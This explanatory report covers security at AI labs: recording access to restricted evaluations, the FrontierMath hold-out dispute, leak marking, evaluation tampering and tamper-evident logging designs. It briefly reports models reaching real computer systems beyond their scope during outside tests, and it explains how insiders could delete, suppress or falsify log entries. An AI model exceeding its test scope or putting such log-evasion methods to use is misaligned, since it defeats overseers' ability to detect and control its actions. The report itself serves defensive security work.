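Hospitals have tried to measure how access controls interfere with work. In the survey of 395 Norwegian health workers, 26.5 percent said that missing access had prevented them from doing tasks. In another study that Hystad cites, 37 percent of hospital respondents said that access controls delayed their work, and 25 percent said they had given care without first checking a patient's record. The researchers could not establish the cause, though staff complained that logging in took too long. These are self-reports from a very different workplace, but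 they suggest that people avoid systems that take too long to access. At a lab, an engineer might keep a private copy of a checkpoint to avoid asking for it again, even though central storage is meant to prevent such copies.

The number of requests probably matters more than how strict each check is. If 200 researchers each make three requests a week and wait 20 minutes for an answer, the lab loses 200 hours a week, the working time of five people. If a narrow interface removes the need for nine in ten requests, the loss falls to 20 hours. The lab can then slow down the few actions that could let a whole model out, such as exporting a checkpoint, raising an egress limit or changing the program that decrypts the weights. If these happen ten times a month, even a day's delay for each is acceptable.

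## How should access to restricted evaluations be recorded?

Egress limits do little to protect restricted evaluations, because the files are small and a thief often doesn't need to copy one. A trader may only want to know whether a model passed, and the dangerous part of a 200-page laboratory transcript may be the few sentences that explain why an experiment keeps failing. An employee can remember either. Access logs therefore have to record which items each person saw, because byte counts would miss this kind of theft.

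### Five kinds of material

An evaluation consists of questions, answer keys, transcripts, scores and written conclusions. Few people need all five, but anyone who can open a shared project folder has access to all of them.

| Material | Who needs it | What a leak gives away |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Their authors and the program that runs the test | The test itself, since a developer can train on it |
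| Answer keys | Their authors and the grading program | The test again, and in biology or chemistry sometimes hazardous knowledge |
| Transcripts | Graders and a few safety researchers | Dangerous instructions and ways around a model's safeguards |
| Scores | The test's managers and the people who decide on a release | News that could move a market |
| Written conclusions | Executives, the board and sometimes a regulator | The same news, with the model's known weaknesses |

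Programs can do most of the reading in a restricted evaluation, since the person who starts a test does not have to see its questions and a grading program can compare answers with the key without displaying it. When a person does open a question or transcript, the log should record its number and version along with the usual fields. The log should record indirect reading the same way. If an engineer asks an internal AI assistant to summarise last week's biology results, the log should list the engineer as a reader of those results.

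### The FrontierMath dispute

FrontierMath is a set of several hundred very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research institute that measures AI progress. Epoch announced it in November 2024. The forum post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* says that contractors signed confidentiality agreements and were told not to email about the problems or put them in shared online editors. On 20 December, OpenAI said its o3 model had scored just over 25 percent. Models such as GPT-4 had scored less than 2 percent, according to Fortune (2025). On the same day, Epoch thanked OpenAI for its support in the FrontierMath paper for the first time.

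The post complained that many of the mathematicians had not known OpenAI was paying for the work. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised in the same thread. He wrote that OpenAI had access to "a large fraction" of the problems and solutions, and that the contract had stopped Epoch from disclosing this. OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the material. Besiroglu also pointed out that OpenAI employees had publicly called FrontierMath a "strongly held out" test.

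Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. It had the statements and solutions for all but 50, which Epoch was still finalising. For those 50, it would receive only the statements. Epoch could test any company's model but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the questions.

Several commenters thought a promise not to train on the problems did not address the main risk. A developer that holds a test can run hundreds of experimental models through it and keep whichever changes raise the score, so the final model suits the test without having trained on it. One contributor asked how anyone would check even a written promise. Access records could have helped, because OpenAI's logs would show whether only a few final evaluations had opened the problem files or development jobs had opened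 them every day.

### What a hold-out set can settle

A hold-out set is a part of the test that the developer does not receive. A model that has memorised the rest should do noticeably worse on the hold-out set. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that OpenAI had solutions to 237 of the 290 problems in the three easier tiers. In Tier 4, the hardest, OpenAI had 28 of the 48 problems, and Epoch withheld the other 20 entirely.

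In the easier tiers, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52 percent of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42 percent of the held-out problems. In Tier 4, it solved 25 percent of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 55 percent of the held-out ones. Epoch found neither difference statistically significant. Two earlier models also did better on the held-out problems in Tier 4. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 50 percent of them and 18 percent of the others, according to Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* found that five of the eight problems GPT-5 Pro solved were held out. If the models had relied on memorised answers in Tier 4, they would have done better on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had, unless the 20 held-out problems happen to be much easier.

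The easier tiers are less reassuring because they have only 53 held-out problems. The gap would have to reach about 15 points to stand out from chance, so a modest advantage could go unnoticed. The economist Paul Romer, in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, objected that OpenAI would still own and see the statements of the 50 new problems. A company with the statements can pay mathematicians to solve them.

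The hold-out set did not explain o3's original score either. Epoch later tested the version of o3 that OpenAI released, and it scored lower. BusinessGhana reported that the original 25 percent was probably an upper bound, from a version with more computing power. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* adds that OpenAI might have used better supporting software or a different set of problems (180 instead of 290). None of these explanations involves cheating, and a record of the model version, settings and question set for each run would have shown which was right.

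Testing a model on a hold-out set also exposes the set. Epoch tested GPT-5.2 Pro by hand on the ChatGPT website, so the held-out questions passed through OpenAI's servers. Commenters on the forum post disagreed about whether a company would look for them there. An evaluator can ask the company not to keep the prompts, but then the company has less evidence if something goes wrong during the test. If the company keeps them, the prompt logs are also restricted evaluation material and need the same access limits as the questions.

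### Canary strings and marked copies

A canary string is a unique marker, usually a long random code, that a test's authors put in every file. A model developer can search its training data for the marker and remove any file that contains it. After training, anyone can prompt the model with the start of the marker. If the model completes it, the model almost certainly trained on text that contained the marker.

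A canary string, a unique code placed in the test files, works well against accidents, such as a program that collects web pages and picks up a copy of the test. A deliberate thief will delete the code first, and people who retype, translate or photograph the questions leave it out without meaning to. A model that reproduces the code may have learned it from a web page about canary strings and never been trained on the questions. Failure to reproduce the code is only weak evidence that the model wasn't trained on the test, since models don't retain most of the text that appears once in their training data.

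Individually marked copies are meant to identify who leaked a document. Suppose a report has 20 places where either of two wordings would do, such as "about" or "roughly". That gives more than a million versions, enough for each reader to have a different one. If the whole report appears online, the lab can look up whose copy it was. A leaked passage that covers only three of the 20 places would still let the lab narrow 200 readers to about 25.

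If each reader's copy is marked differently, two readers who compare copies will find the differences and can mix them. A summary in someone's own words contains no mark. Like an access log, a mark identifies the account a copy belongs to, but an intruder may have taken that copy.

Marking test questions by rewording them takes more care, because a small change can make a question harder. An alternative is to give each outside evaluator one extra question with an arbitrary wrong answer in the answer key. If a model later gives that answer, it probably learned it from that evaluator's copy. The lab must leave the extra question out of the score. It can't mark scores by varying them between copies, because executives who see different numbers might make different decisions.

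### When an outsider runs the test

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) proposes an Access–Risk Matrix for outside evaluators. Its authors work with the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence research organisation, and drew on 39 experts, with support from Google. The matrix rates how much each type of access, such as querying a model or reading its weights, contributes to each type of security risk. A high rating means an attack would be significantly harder without that access. A medium rating means the access helps meaningfully, and a low rating means it contributes only a little or indirectly.

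For example, a contractor might test whether a model with its safeguards removed can help with dangerous biology. The contractor can query the model and holds the questions and transcripts, so two rows of the matrix apply.

| Risk | Querying the model | Evaluation data and results | In this example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing safeguards | High | Medium | Already off, so the contractor has nothing to bypass |
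| Use as a weapon | Medium | Low | Transcripts may contain working instructions |
| Accidental exposure | Low | High | Someone saves transcripts to an ordinary shared folder |
| Stolen credentials | Medium | Medium | An intruder logs in as the contractor |
| Access that outlasts the contract | Medium | Not rated | The account or the folder stays open |

Hurel and colleagues call their ratings indicative and open to reclassification, and the ratings need adjusting for this case. A rating of "low" for the misuse of evaluation data looks wrong when the data is a set of virology transcripts. The unrated cell also matters, because a contractor who can still open the transcripts a year later has kept access beyond the contract. Hurel and colleagues cite a company working for Anthropic that left a folder of guidance for training its models open to anyone, though there was no evidence that anyone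 had misused it.

Recommended controls include access limited to the task, a reviewed log of each session, rules for storing transcripts, and credentials that expire automatically. For the biology test, the lab could host a workspace where each of the contractor's staff logs in by name, sees one transcript at a time and cannot export files. The session log would then show, for example, who opened transcripts 40 to 52 and when. If the contractor stores the transcripts on its own machines, the lab depends on the contractor's logs, so before the work starts it should secure the right to inspect them.

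The lab and the evaluator each have reasons to distrust the other's logs. A lab that records everything an evaluator does also learns the evaluator's private questions and can prepare its next model for them. One compromise is for the lab to log names, times and question numbers while the evaluator keeps the list that links numbers to questions. This compromise works only if the lab also restricts who can read the prompts on its servers.

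In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that its security drive that spring had missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". It had monitored some high-risk evaluations, but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. After models reached real computer systems during outside tests, Anthropic asked organisations that test unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to monitor each run continuously and stop it if the model exceeds its scope. Those rules cover the model's conduct, so a lab needs separate records of what the testers read. Sampling is a weak check on either, because reviewers who look at 5 percent of transcripts have a 95 percent chance of missing a single important transcript.

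### Trading on results

Prediction markets let people bet on events, including events inside companies. Within days of the FrontierMath dispute, a commenter set up a market on o3's performance. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* notes that such markets have courted bettors with inside information, claiming that their bets are a useful signal.

OpenAI fired an employee who had used its confidential information on prediction markets such as Polymarket. Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*, quoting Wired, reports that the executive Fidji Simo told staff about the dismissal in an internal message. OpenAI has not named the employee or described the trades, so it is unclear whether they involved evaluation results.

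The Google case is better documented and did not involve AI evaluations. In May 2026 prosecutors charged Michele Spagnuolo, a security engineer, with commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering. According to ABC News' *Google information security engineer charged with using inside information to make $1M* (2026), he allegedly used confidential search data to bet on which people would top Google's list of the year's searches, and made $1.2 million. The market odds on the winning name had been close to zero. Spagnuolo did not enter a plea at the first hearing.

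An FBI official quoted by the Department of Justice spoke of "elevated access", but Google said the tool was available to all its employees. If Google is right, a list of who had permission to use the tool would not have narrowed the suspects, but a log of who had looked up the name before the bet could have. A log can't connect an employee to a pseudonymous betting account. Fortune (2026) reports that the FBI traced the account's cryptocurrency payments.

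Access records are much more useful for identifying an insider who bets on evaluation scores if that person bets repeatedly. Suppose 40 people at a lab can open its results, and on average 12 of them have seen any given score before a suspicious bet. One bet leaves 12 suspects. If each person's viewing were independent from one score to the next, five bets on five different scores would leave about one chance in ten that at least one innocent person had seen all five. In practice, the evaluation team sees nearly every score first, so its members will always be among the suspects, and the records will miss anyone who only heard the score from a colleague.

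### Altered, rerun or withheld

Leaks are only half of the problem, because someone who wants a model released may change what its evaluation shows. The RUSI matrix covers tampering with the model but does not rate tampering with the results. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, write that public information rarely reveals whether a company softened or withheld negative findings. Internal records could reveal it, if the lab builds them for that purpose:

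1. Before the test, the team registers the model's fingerprint, the versions of the questions, key and grading program, the settings, the number of runs, the result that would count as dangerous and the people who must receive it.
2. The scheduler numbers every run, including those that crash, and asks for a reason before any rerun.
3. The system saves each change of grade as a new version, with the name of the person who made it and why.
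4. The written report lists the runs it relies on, and the system keeps earlier drafts.
5. The log shows when each decision-maker opened the report, which the lab can compare with the time of the release decision.

Numbering the runs exposes selective reruns. If a model passes a safety test 30 percent of the time, a team that runs the test ten times has a 97 percent chance of getting at least one pass to report. A report that cites only run 7 should prompt someone to ask about the first six. The lab can also check the run numbers against its key service's log, which may reveal unrecorded tests. Reruns can be legitimate, though. GPT-5 Pro solved six Tier 4 problems in each of two runs but eight different problems across both, and Epoch AI published the combined figure, labeled as the result of two attempts.

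Version numbers help separate corrections from tampering. In June 2026, Epoch AI fixed or removed 42 percent of FrontierMath's problems because of errors. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* gives the date and the number of problems changed, and Epoch kept the old version available. Without that history, readers could not tell whether a score rose because the model was better or because someone edited the answers.

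Some misconduct would still leave no trace in these records. A researcher can try the questions informally in an ordinary chat window and register the official test only once the answers look good. Softened wording is hard to judge even with every draft available, because changing "can" to "might" may be an honest correction. A log can show that an executive opened a report five minutes before approving a release, but not that the executive read it. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors' full reports go to boards and executives, and in some cases to regulators. If the evaluators send those reports themselves, a manager who wants to hide a bad result has to stop several people from receiving it.

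## How can a log reveal that someone has altered it?

Every record described so far loses its value if people can rewrite it to hide what they did. Suppose an administrator copies an unreleased model's weights at 02:17 and deletes the log entry at 02:40. If the log is an ordinary file, an investigator who reads it a month later will find no sign of the copying or the deletion. In its complaint, xAI accuses Xuechen Li of deleting logs to hide his copying.

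A tamper-evident log would let the investigator detect the deletion, though it might not prevent it. Preventing deletion takes hardware that can write but not erase. *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1998) gives write-once discs and paper printouts as examples, and recalls that Clifford Stoll once attached a printer to a networked computer for this purpose. Cryptography is cheaper and needs no special storage, but it reveals tampering only if somebody checks the log.

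### Hashes and signatures

The designs below all use the hash functions that identify datasets and checkpoints. SHA-256, a widely used one, produces 32-byte hashes. These functions are one-way, meaning nobody can feasibly recover an unknown input from its hash.

A digital signature shows who produced a message as well as whether it has changed. A hash can't show who produced it, because anyone can compute one. The signer keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. Software combines the private key with the message's hash to produce the signature, and anyone can check the signature with the public key. If even one character of the message changes, the check fails, and only someone with the private key can produce a new signature that passes.

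A message authentication code (MAC) is a faster alternative that uses the same secret key to make and check a tag, so anyone who can check a tag can also forge one.

If a lab signed each log entry separately, checking the signatures would reveal edited entries but not deleted ones, because the signatures on the remaining entries would still be valid. To reveal deletions, the log also has to link the entries to one another.

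### A chain of hashes

In a hash chain, each new link is a hash of the previous link and the new entry. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, write the rule like this, where X is an entry, C is a link and ‖ means "joined to":

```
C[i] = H( C[i−1] ‖ X[i] )
```

A toy function shows the effect. It multiplies the first number by 7 and the second by 3, adds the results and keeps the last two digits. It has only 100 possible outputs, so it would be useless for real security. Suppose a log has five entries, each represented by a two-digit number, and the chain starts from 0. Entry 3 records the theft. Its link is 58, the last two digits of 7 × 87 + 3 × 83 = 858.

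| Entry | Number | Original link | Links if entry 3 becomes 20 | Links if entry 3 disappears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 36 | 36 | 36 |
| 2 | 45 | 87 | 87 | 87 |
| 3 | 83 | 58 | 69 | – |
| 4 | 31 | 99 | 76 | 02 |
| 5 | 60 | 73 | 12 | 94 |

Changing the log changes every link after that point. If an administrator deletes entry 3 and leaves the old links in place, anyone who recomputes the chain will find that the link stored for entry 4 no longer matches.

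A competent administrator will recompute the links too, which takes a computer almost no time. The forged chain then ends in 94 and is consistent. Only someone who saved the original 73 can tell that it is false, so a lab has to keep a recent link somewhere the administrator cannot reach. Schneier and Kelsey describe a protocol in which two machines do this for each other by exchanging their latest links, with each machine entering the other's link in its own log. An insider who rewrites one log then has to rewrite the other as well.

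Signing the latest link does not help if the signing key is on the machine the administrator controls, because the administrator can sign the forged chain.

### Keys that change after every entry

Schneier and Kelsey's answer was to destroy each key as soon as the machine has used it. Their design involves an untrusted machine that keeps the log and a trusted machine that checks it from time to time. The two share a secret starting key, A[1]. For each entry, the untrusted machine encrypts the text and then computes three values:

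```
Y[j]   = hash( Y[j−1], encrypted entry j, type of entry j )
Z[j]   = MAC( key A[j], Y[j] )
A[j+1] = hash( "Increment Hash", A[j] )
```

Y is the hash chain, and Z is an authentication tag that proves the machine had key A[j] when it wrote the entry. The last line computes the next key, which overwrites the old one.

Suppose the administrator takes over the machine after it has written five entries, when it holds only A[6]. To change entry 3, the administrator needs new tags for entries 3, 4 and 5, which require keys A[3], A[4] and A[5]. Calculating those keys from A[6] would mean running the hash function backwards. The trusted machine still has A[1], so it can run the function forwards, recreate every key and check every tag.

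The administrator can also delete everything from entry 3 onwards, but cannot continue the log from there, because the next valid entry would need A[3]. The trusted machine will find a log that stops at entry 2. Schneier and Kelsey have the logging machine write a closing entry and then erase its last key when a log ends normally, so that the trusted machine can tell a finished log from a cut one.

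This property, called forward security, means that stealing the current key does not let an attacker forge earlier records. The cryptographers Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee defined it formally and applied it to access logs. Their main building block is a generator that uses a secret state to produce a new key and a new state, then erases the old state.

The design also lets a lab limit which log entries a reviewer can read. The machine derives each entry's encryption key from A[j] and the entry's type, so the trusted machine can give a reviewer the keys to only some types of entry. The reviewer can read those entries and verify the whole chain, but cannot forge anything. A lab could use this to let a contractor check records of key releases without seeing who opened which biology transcript.

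Even with evolving keys, an intruder may be able to delete entries from the end of the log undetected. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib et al., 2025) describes such an attack on an earlier system, KennyLoggings, which stored its tags unencrypted beside the entries. An intruder could delete the most recent entries and restore the tag that was valid before they were added, and the shortened log would pass verification. The paper's own system, Nitro, keeps one running tag in memory that combines the tags of all entries so far, and encrypts any copy it saves to disk. An intruder who cuts the log back to entry 2 would need the running tag as it stood at entry 2, but has only the current one. The encrypted copies also help an auditor find how much of a damaged log is still genuine.

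Many loggers queue events and write them to disk a moment later, so an intruder who gains control quickly enough can edit the queue. Nitro instead signs each event in the operating system's kernel as it happens.

For a lab, the larger problem is that these measures protect only the entries written before an attacker took control of the machine. Schneier and Kelsey say that no security measure can protect later entries, since the machine will then write whatever the attacker wants. An outside hacker has to break in first, and the break-in may leave entries that the hacker cannot remove. An administrator who has run the machine since its installation could have copied A[1] on the first day and used it to compute every later key. Evolving keys are therefore a good defence against intruders but a poor one against whoever runs the logging machine.

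Evolving keys also solve a problem that many lab servers do not have. Schneier and Kelsey point out that a machine with a fast, reliable and constant connection to a trusted machine can send each entry there immediately. Evolving keys are more useful on laptops and at remote sites that may lose their connection. In either case, the machine that receives the entries also has an administrator, who has to be trusted.

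### Merkle trees

Crosby and Wallach make the harsher assumption that the machine keeping the log may be dishonest from the start. It must regularly prove to outside auditors that it has not changed anything. With a hash chain, each proof would have to cover every entry since the auditor's last saved link. Crosby and Wallach shortened the proofs by arranging the hashes in a Merkle tree, where changing any record in the log changes the one short value at the top.

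The tree below holds eight entries. Each letter in the bottom row is the hash of one entry, and each letter above is the hash of the two below it. The numbers come from the same toy function, and the first five entries are the same as before.

```
                        root = 47
                 /                     \
            m = 55                     n = 54
           /      \                   /      \
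      i = 19      j = 74         k = 37      l = 65
      /    \      /    \         /    \      /    \
   a=12  b=45  c=83  d=31     e=60  f=39  g=26  h=61

Entry: 1     2     3     4        5     6     7     8
```

For example, j is 7 × 83 + 3 × 31 = 674, which leaves 74. Changing any entry changes every hash on the path above it, including the root. Real trees put a 0 in front of each entry and a 1 in front of each pair before hashing them, so that nobody can pass off a pair of hashes as an entry.

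**An inclusion proof** shows that a particular entry is in the log. Suppose an auditor has saved the root, 47, and wants to confirm that entry 3 is still there. The log server sends the entry and three hashes: d = 31, i = 19 and n = 54. The auditor then works up the tree:

1. Combine c and d: 7 × 83 + 3 × 31 = 674, so j = 74.
2. Combine i and j: 7 × 19 + 3 × 74 = 355, so m = 55.
3. Combine m and n: 7 × 55 + 3 × 54 = 547, so the root is 47.

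The result matches, although the auditor has seen none of the other seven entries. If the administrator had changed entry 3 to 20, the same steps would give 33, 32 and 86, and the check would fail.

**A consistency proof** shows that a newer log contains everything in an older one, unchanged and in the same order. An inclusion proof cannot show this, because a dishonest server could build a new tree with a different history and prove that its entries are in that. Suppose the auditor saved a root when the log had only six entries. At that point the tree consisted of m and k, so the root was 7 × 55 + 3 × 37 = 496, or 96. The log now has eight entries and a root of 47. The server sends m = 55, k = 37 and l = 65, and the auditor does two calculations:

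1. Rebuild the old root from m and k. This gives 96, which matches the saved value.
2. Rebuild the new root. Combining k and l gives 7 × 37 + 3 × 65 = 454, so n = 54. Combining m and n gives 47, which also matches.

The same m and k produced both roots, so the first six entries are the same in both trees.

Suppose the administrator changes entry 3 to 20 after the auditor has saved 96. In the altered tree, m is 32 and the root is 86. If the server sends the new m, the auditor's first calculation gives 35 instead of 96. If it sends the old m, the first calculation gives 96, but the second gives 47 instead of 86. With a real hash function, the administrator cannot feasibly find values that satisfy both calculations.

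Doubling the number of entries adds only one hash to an inclusion proof. A log of 1,048,576 (2²⁰) entries has 20 levels above the bottom row, so a proof needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes if each hash is 32 bytes long. A proof for a log of about a billion entries needs 30 hashes, or 960 bytes.

The best-known use of such trees is Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. If a certificate authority issues a certificate for a site to an impostor, the site's owner can find it by watching the logs. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, defines essentially the same tree as Crosby and Wallach and gives exact procedures for both proofs. A consistency proof needs at most one more hash than the tree has levels, so 21 hashes, or 672 bytes, are enough for the log of 1,048,576 entries. They add that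 the method would work for any kind of data. The specification does not cover split views, in which a log shows different versions to different readers.

### What each design costs, and when it works

The table compares the designs for a log of 1,048,576 entries with 32-byte hashes and tags.

| Design | Data needed to check one old entry | Extra storage | When an auditor can detect tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
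| Hash chain | Every later link, about 17 megabytes on average | 34 megabytes | On recomputing the chain, with a link saved after the original entry |
| Evolving keys | The whole log up to a recent entry | 67 megabytes | When the trusted machine next checks the log |
| Merkle tree | 20 hashes, 640 bytes | 67 megabytes | At the next proof, with a root saved after the original entry |

Storage hardly matters. If each entry takes two kilobytes, the log itself occupies about two gigabytes, so even the larger figure adds only about 3 percent. The difference in proof size is much more important, because auditors who have to download half a log for every question will ask few questions. In an experiment with 80 million entries, Crosby and Wallach's tree proved that a randomly chosen entry was present with about 3 kilobytes, where a hash chain would have needed 800 megabytes. (Their proofs exceed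 the theoretical minimum partly because they attached searchable labels to each hash.)

These designs work only if someone checks. Crosby and Wallach stress that if whoever controls the log server knows nobody will examine a particular root, they can safely tamper with the entries that only that root covers. They suggest that auditors could save effort by checking a random selection of roots. That would soon catch someone who tampers regularly. If auditors check one root in ten, a person who falsifies a new entry every day has only about a 4 percent chance of going undetected for a month. But a weight thief may need to delete only one entry, and would then have about a 90 percent chance of success by acting before the next check, so a lab should have its auditors check every root.

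Crosby and Wallach's prototype shows that this is practical. On one core of an ordinary 2009 processor, it added 1,750 entries a second and signed a new root after each one. Signing took 83 percent of the time, and moving it to other processors raised the speed to 10,500 entries a second. Crosby and Wallach estimated that signing one root for every 16 entries would allow about 17,000 entries a second on the original core. Entries that share a signature are still protected, because each entry's owner can ask for an inclusion proof against the shared root.

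The prototype could produce 8,600 inclusion proofs a second for recent entries held in memory, but only 32 a second for entries scattered across a hard disk. Modern solid-state drives would narrow that gap. The prototype also used SHA-1, which cryptographers have since broken, so a lab should copy the log's structure but use a hash function that is still secure.

Zhao and colleagues measured a harder task, logging what programs ask a busy Linux machine to do. They compared Nitro with QuickLog2, which they considered the best earlier tamper-evident system, in seven stress tests:

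| | QuickLog2 | Nitro |
|---|---|---|
| Entries lost in the stress tests | 31 to 98 percent | 0 to 2.2 percent |
| Entries lost while compiling the Linux kernel | 31 percent | None |
| Entries lost while a program read and wrote constantly | 98 percent | 2.2 percent |

QuickLog2 also increased the test programs' processor time by 16 to 895 percent. Nitro's overhead was 10 to 25 times lower in the stress tests and 2 to 10 times lower in tests with ordinary software such as a web browser. Much of the improvement came from letting each of the machine's 36 logical processor cores sign its own entries. When Zhao and colleagues simulated two known attacks, Nitro detected the altered logs every time and identified which entries were still genuine.

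The losses are more worrying than the delays, because a log passes every check even if the system dropped an event before signing it. An insider could therefore hide a theft by overloading the machine first. A faster variant, Nitro-R, deliberately drops repeated events, including repeated reads of a file. Under Nitro-R, a program that copies a checkpoint in thousands of identical steps might leave only a few entries, and a lab that adds up the bytes each account has read would get the wrong total. Zhao and colleagues recommend the ordinary version where the log's integrity matters most.

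### A Merkle tree for weight access

A lab's log of key releases is small by these standards. If the key service releases 100,000 decryption keys a day, the log grows by just over one entry a second. After ten years it would hold 365 million entries, and an inclusion proof would need 29 hashes, or 928 bytes. Even a log of every read from storage is manageable, since a thousand loads a day at 17,000 entries each would average about 200 entries a second. Many servers starting at once could briefly exceed the 1,750 entries a second that the 2009 prototype could sign.

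The lab has to divide the work so that no administrator controls all of it. One arrangement has the key service write the entries, a separate log server sign them, and auditors outside both teams check them:

1. A program asks the key service for the key to a checkpoint. The key service writes an entry with the person, machine, file and approval, and sends it to the log server.
2. The log server adds the entry to the tree and signs the new root. Its private key stays inside a hardware security module. It returns the signed root and an inclusion proof.
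3. The key service checks both, and only then releases the decryption key. It also sends the signed root to the auditors.
4. The auditors ask the log server for a consistency proof between this root and the last one they saved. If the proof is good, they save the new root.

The auditors might be the lab's internal audit team and an outside firm. They need only the public key and the latest root, so the lab does not have to show them the entries. The engineers who look after the weights should have no account on the log server, and the team that runs the log server should have no access to the weights.

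Suppose the administrator who copied the weights at 02:17 has a friend on the log server team, who deletes the entry at 02:40. The auditors received a root covering that entry within seconds of the key release. When the next program requests a key, perhaps a minute after the deletion, the log server has to prove that its new root is consistent with the one the auditors saved, and it cannot. The friend can make the hardware module sign a false root, but the auditors then hold two signed roots that contradict each other, and anyone with the public key can verify the signatures. This proves that someone with control of the log server or its signing key changed the log, but it does not identify the person.

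It also doesn't restore the entry, since the root contains only hashes. The key service should therefore send a second copy of each entry to storage that the log server team cannot reach. If the key service has also kept the inclusion proof from step 2, investigators can use it to show that the copy is the original entry, not one that a third person invented to frame the administrator.

Waiting for the log server before releasing a key adds very little delay, because even the 2009 prototype needed only about half a millisecond to sign a root. The bigger problem is that no program can load a model if the log server fails. A lab that serves customers will want several log servers, and an emergency override in case they all fail. Anyone planning a theft would then have a reason to make the log servers fail and use the override.

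Cloud providers offer simpler protection. According to *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which proposes a tamper-evident log for AI agents, AWS's CloudTrail service supplies digests that let customers check their logs for changes, but customers have to trust AWS as the operator. This may be a reasonable division of duties for a lab that suspects one of its own engineers, provided the engineer cannot turn the logging off, but it is much less useful if the suspect is a technician at AWS.

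### Searching and deleting without breaking the proofs

An investigator is more likely to ask for every time a person, rather than a program, opened checkpoint 112 than for a single numbered entry. If there were ten such entries, a malicious log server could return nine genuine ones, each with a valid inclusion proof, and leave out the tenth.

Crosby and Wallach address this by adding labels to the tree. The key service might mark an entry "human read", for example, and a hash higher in the tree carries the same mark if either branch below it contains such an entry. The server includes the marks in what it hashes, so changing one alters the root. When the investigator asks for all human reads, the server must open every marked branch and can skip only unmarked ones, so the investigator can verify that the list is complete. The lab has to choose the kinds of label when it sets up the log,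 because it cannot add new ones later. The method also depends on the key service labelling each entry correctly.

The same labels let a lab delete old records without hiding anything. It might discard routine program reads after a year but keep human reads for ten. The server removes the unmarked branches and keeps one hash and label for each, which proves that the branch contained nothing the lab had promised to keep. In a test on four million entries, Crosby and Wallach deleted everything except the records of one computer, which removed 98 percent of the entries and 95 percent of the tree. After such a deletion, the server can no longer produce proofs for roots issued within the deleted stretch, so the auditors have to finish checking those roots before the deletion.

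## What can a tamper-evident log miss?

Someone who cannot secretly change a log entry may still be able to stop the system from writing it, or make the system write a false one. Hash chains and Merkle trees don't prevent either. If an auditor saved a root after the log committed an entry, and every consistency proof since then has passed, that entry has not changed, moved or disappeared. The proofs don't show that every event produced an entry, or that any entry was true. For example, a colleague scanned Linwei Ding's badge at Google, creating a false door record that a Merkle tree would have preserved unchanged.

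### Events that never reach the log

In April 2026, Certainly, a company that issues security certificates to websites, lost thousands of log entries without being attacked. Its preliminary incident report, *Certainly* (djeffery, 2026), explains that staff were testing how many certificates the system could issue. They reached 280 to 360 a second, which overloaded the channel that carried messages to the log. The system kept issuing certificates, but 5,868 of them lacked some or all of their log entries. All but one of those came from the test. The company found the gap during its annual audit, after all the affected certificates, which were valid for 30 days, had expired.

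Hashing can't reveal that an entry never reached the log, because it covers only the entries that arrive. An auditor needs an independent count to compare with the log, such as the number of servers that loaded a model.

If a lab's key service waits for the log server to record each request before it releases a decryption key, an overloaded log server blocks access instead of letting it go unrecorded. The log can still miss access that doesn't go through the key service, such as when someone reads a decrypted copy of the weights from a server's memory.

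### False entries

An attacker who controls a machine can make it log anything. Running the logging program under confidential computing makes this harder, because administrators cannot alter the program and attestation shows which program signed each entry. But the lab then has to trust the chip's manufacturer and whoever approved the program. Confidential computing still doesn't show whether the engineer named in an entry was at the keyboard, so the lab should compare the entry with a record from another system, such as the network log, which a thief would also have to falsify.

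False entries can also be accidental. IPng Networks, which runs public certificate logs, retired one in September 2025 after a software bug put incorrect data in two entries. An operator cannot correct a committed entry without changing the root, so a lab that finds an error should add a correction and leave the original in place.

### Cutting off the latest records

In a crash attack, an intruder deletes or edits the newest entries in a log and then crashes the machine, so that the loss looks like damage from an ordinary crash. Earlier work had assumed that the intruder could not read the log file first. In *Secure Logging with Security against Adaptive Crash Attack*, Avizheh, Safavi-Naini and Li (2019) considered an insider who watches the log grow and can return the system to an earlier state. They showed that existing designs failed against this insider, even when the system had some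 protected memory. They proposed a scheme that uses two keys that change at different rates, and proved it secure.

Heartbeat records are a simpler defence. The machine writes a sealed record at fixed intervals even if nothing has happened, so a missing record is suspicious. Dörre and Ottenhues recommend this in *Security Analysis of Forward Secure Log Sealing in Journald* and use 15-minute intervals in their example. That would be too long for weights, because someone copying 1.1 terabytes at ten gigabits a second could start just after one seal and finish just before the next. If they then took over the machine, they would hold the sealing key that covers the whole theft. One-minute intervals would leave only about 75 gigabytes of copying unsealed.

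Heartbeats require a trustworthy clock and staff who investigate when one is missing. Ignoring brief outages is risky because a log's operator can use them to hide a split view, which means showing different versions of the log to different people. Ryan Sleevi, who worked on Google's Chrome browser, pointed this out in *November 2015 Google ‘pilot’ and ‘aviator’ logged 3 certs with invalid signatures* (2016).

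Write-once storage protects records only once they reach it, and it requires trust in whoever has physical custody of the discs.

### Deletion before commitment

Some logs acknowledge an entry before adding it to the tree. Certificate Transparency, the public system for logging website certificates, works this way because companies issue certificates within seconds and could not wait up to a day for the log. As Educated Guesswork explains, the log returns a signed promise to add the certificate soon. Until the log adds the certificate, that promise is the only evidence that the entry should exist.

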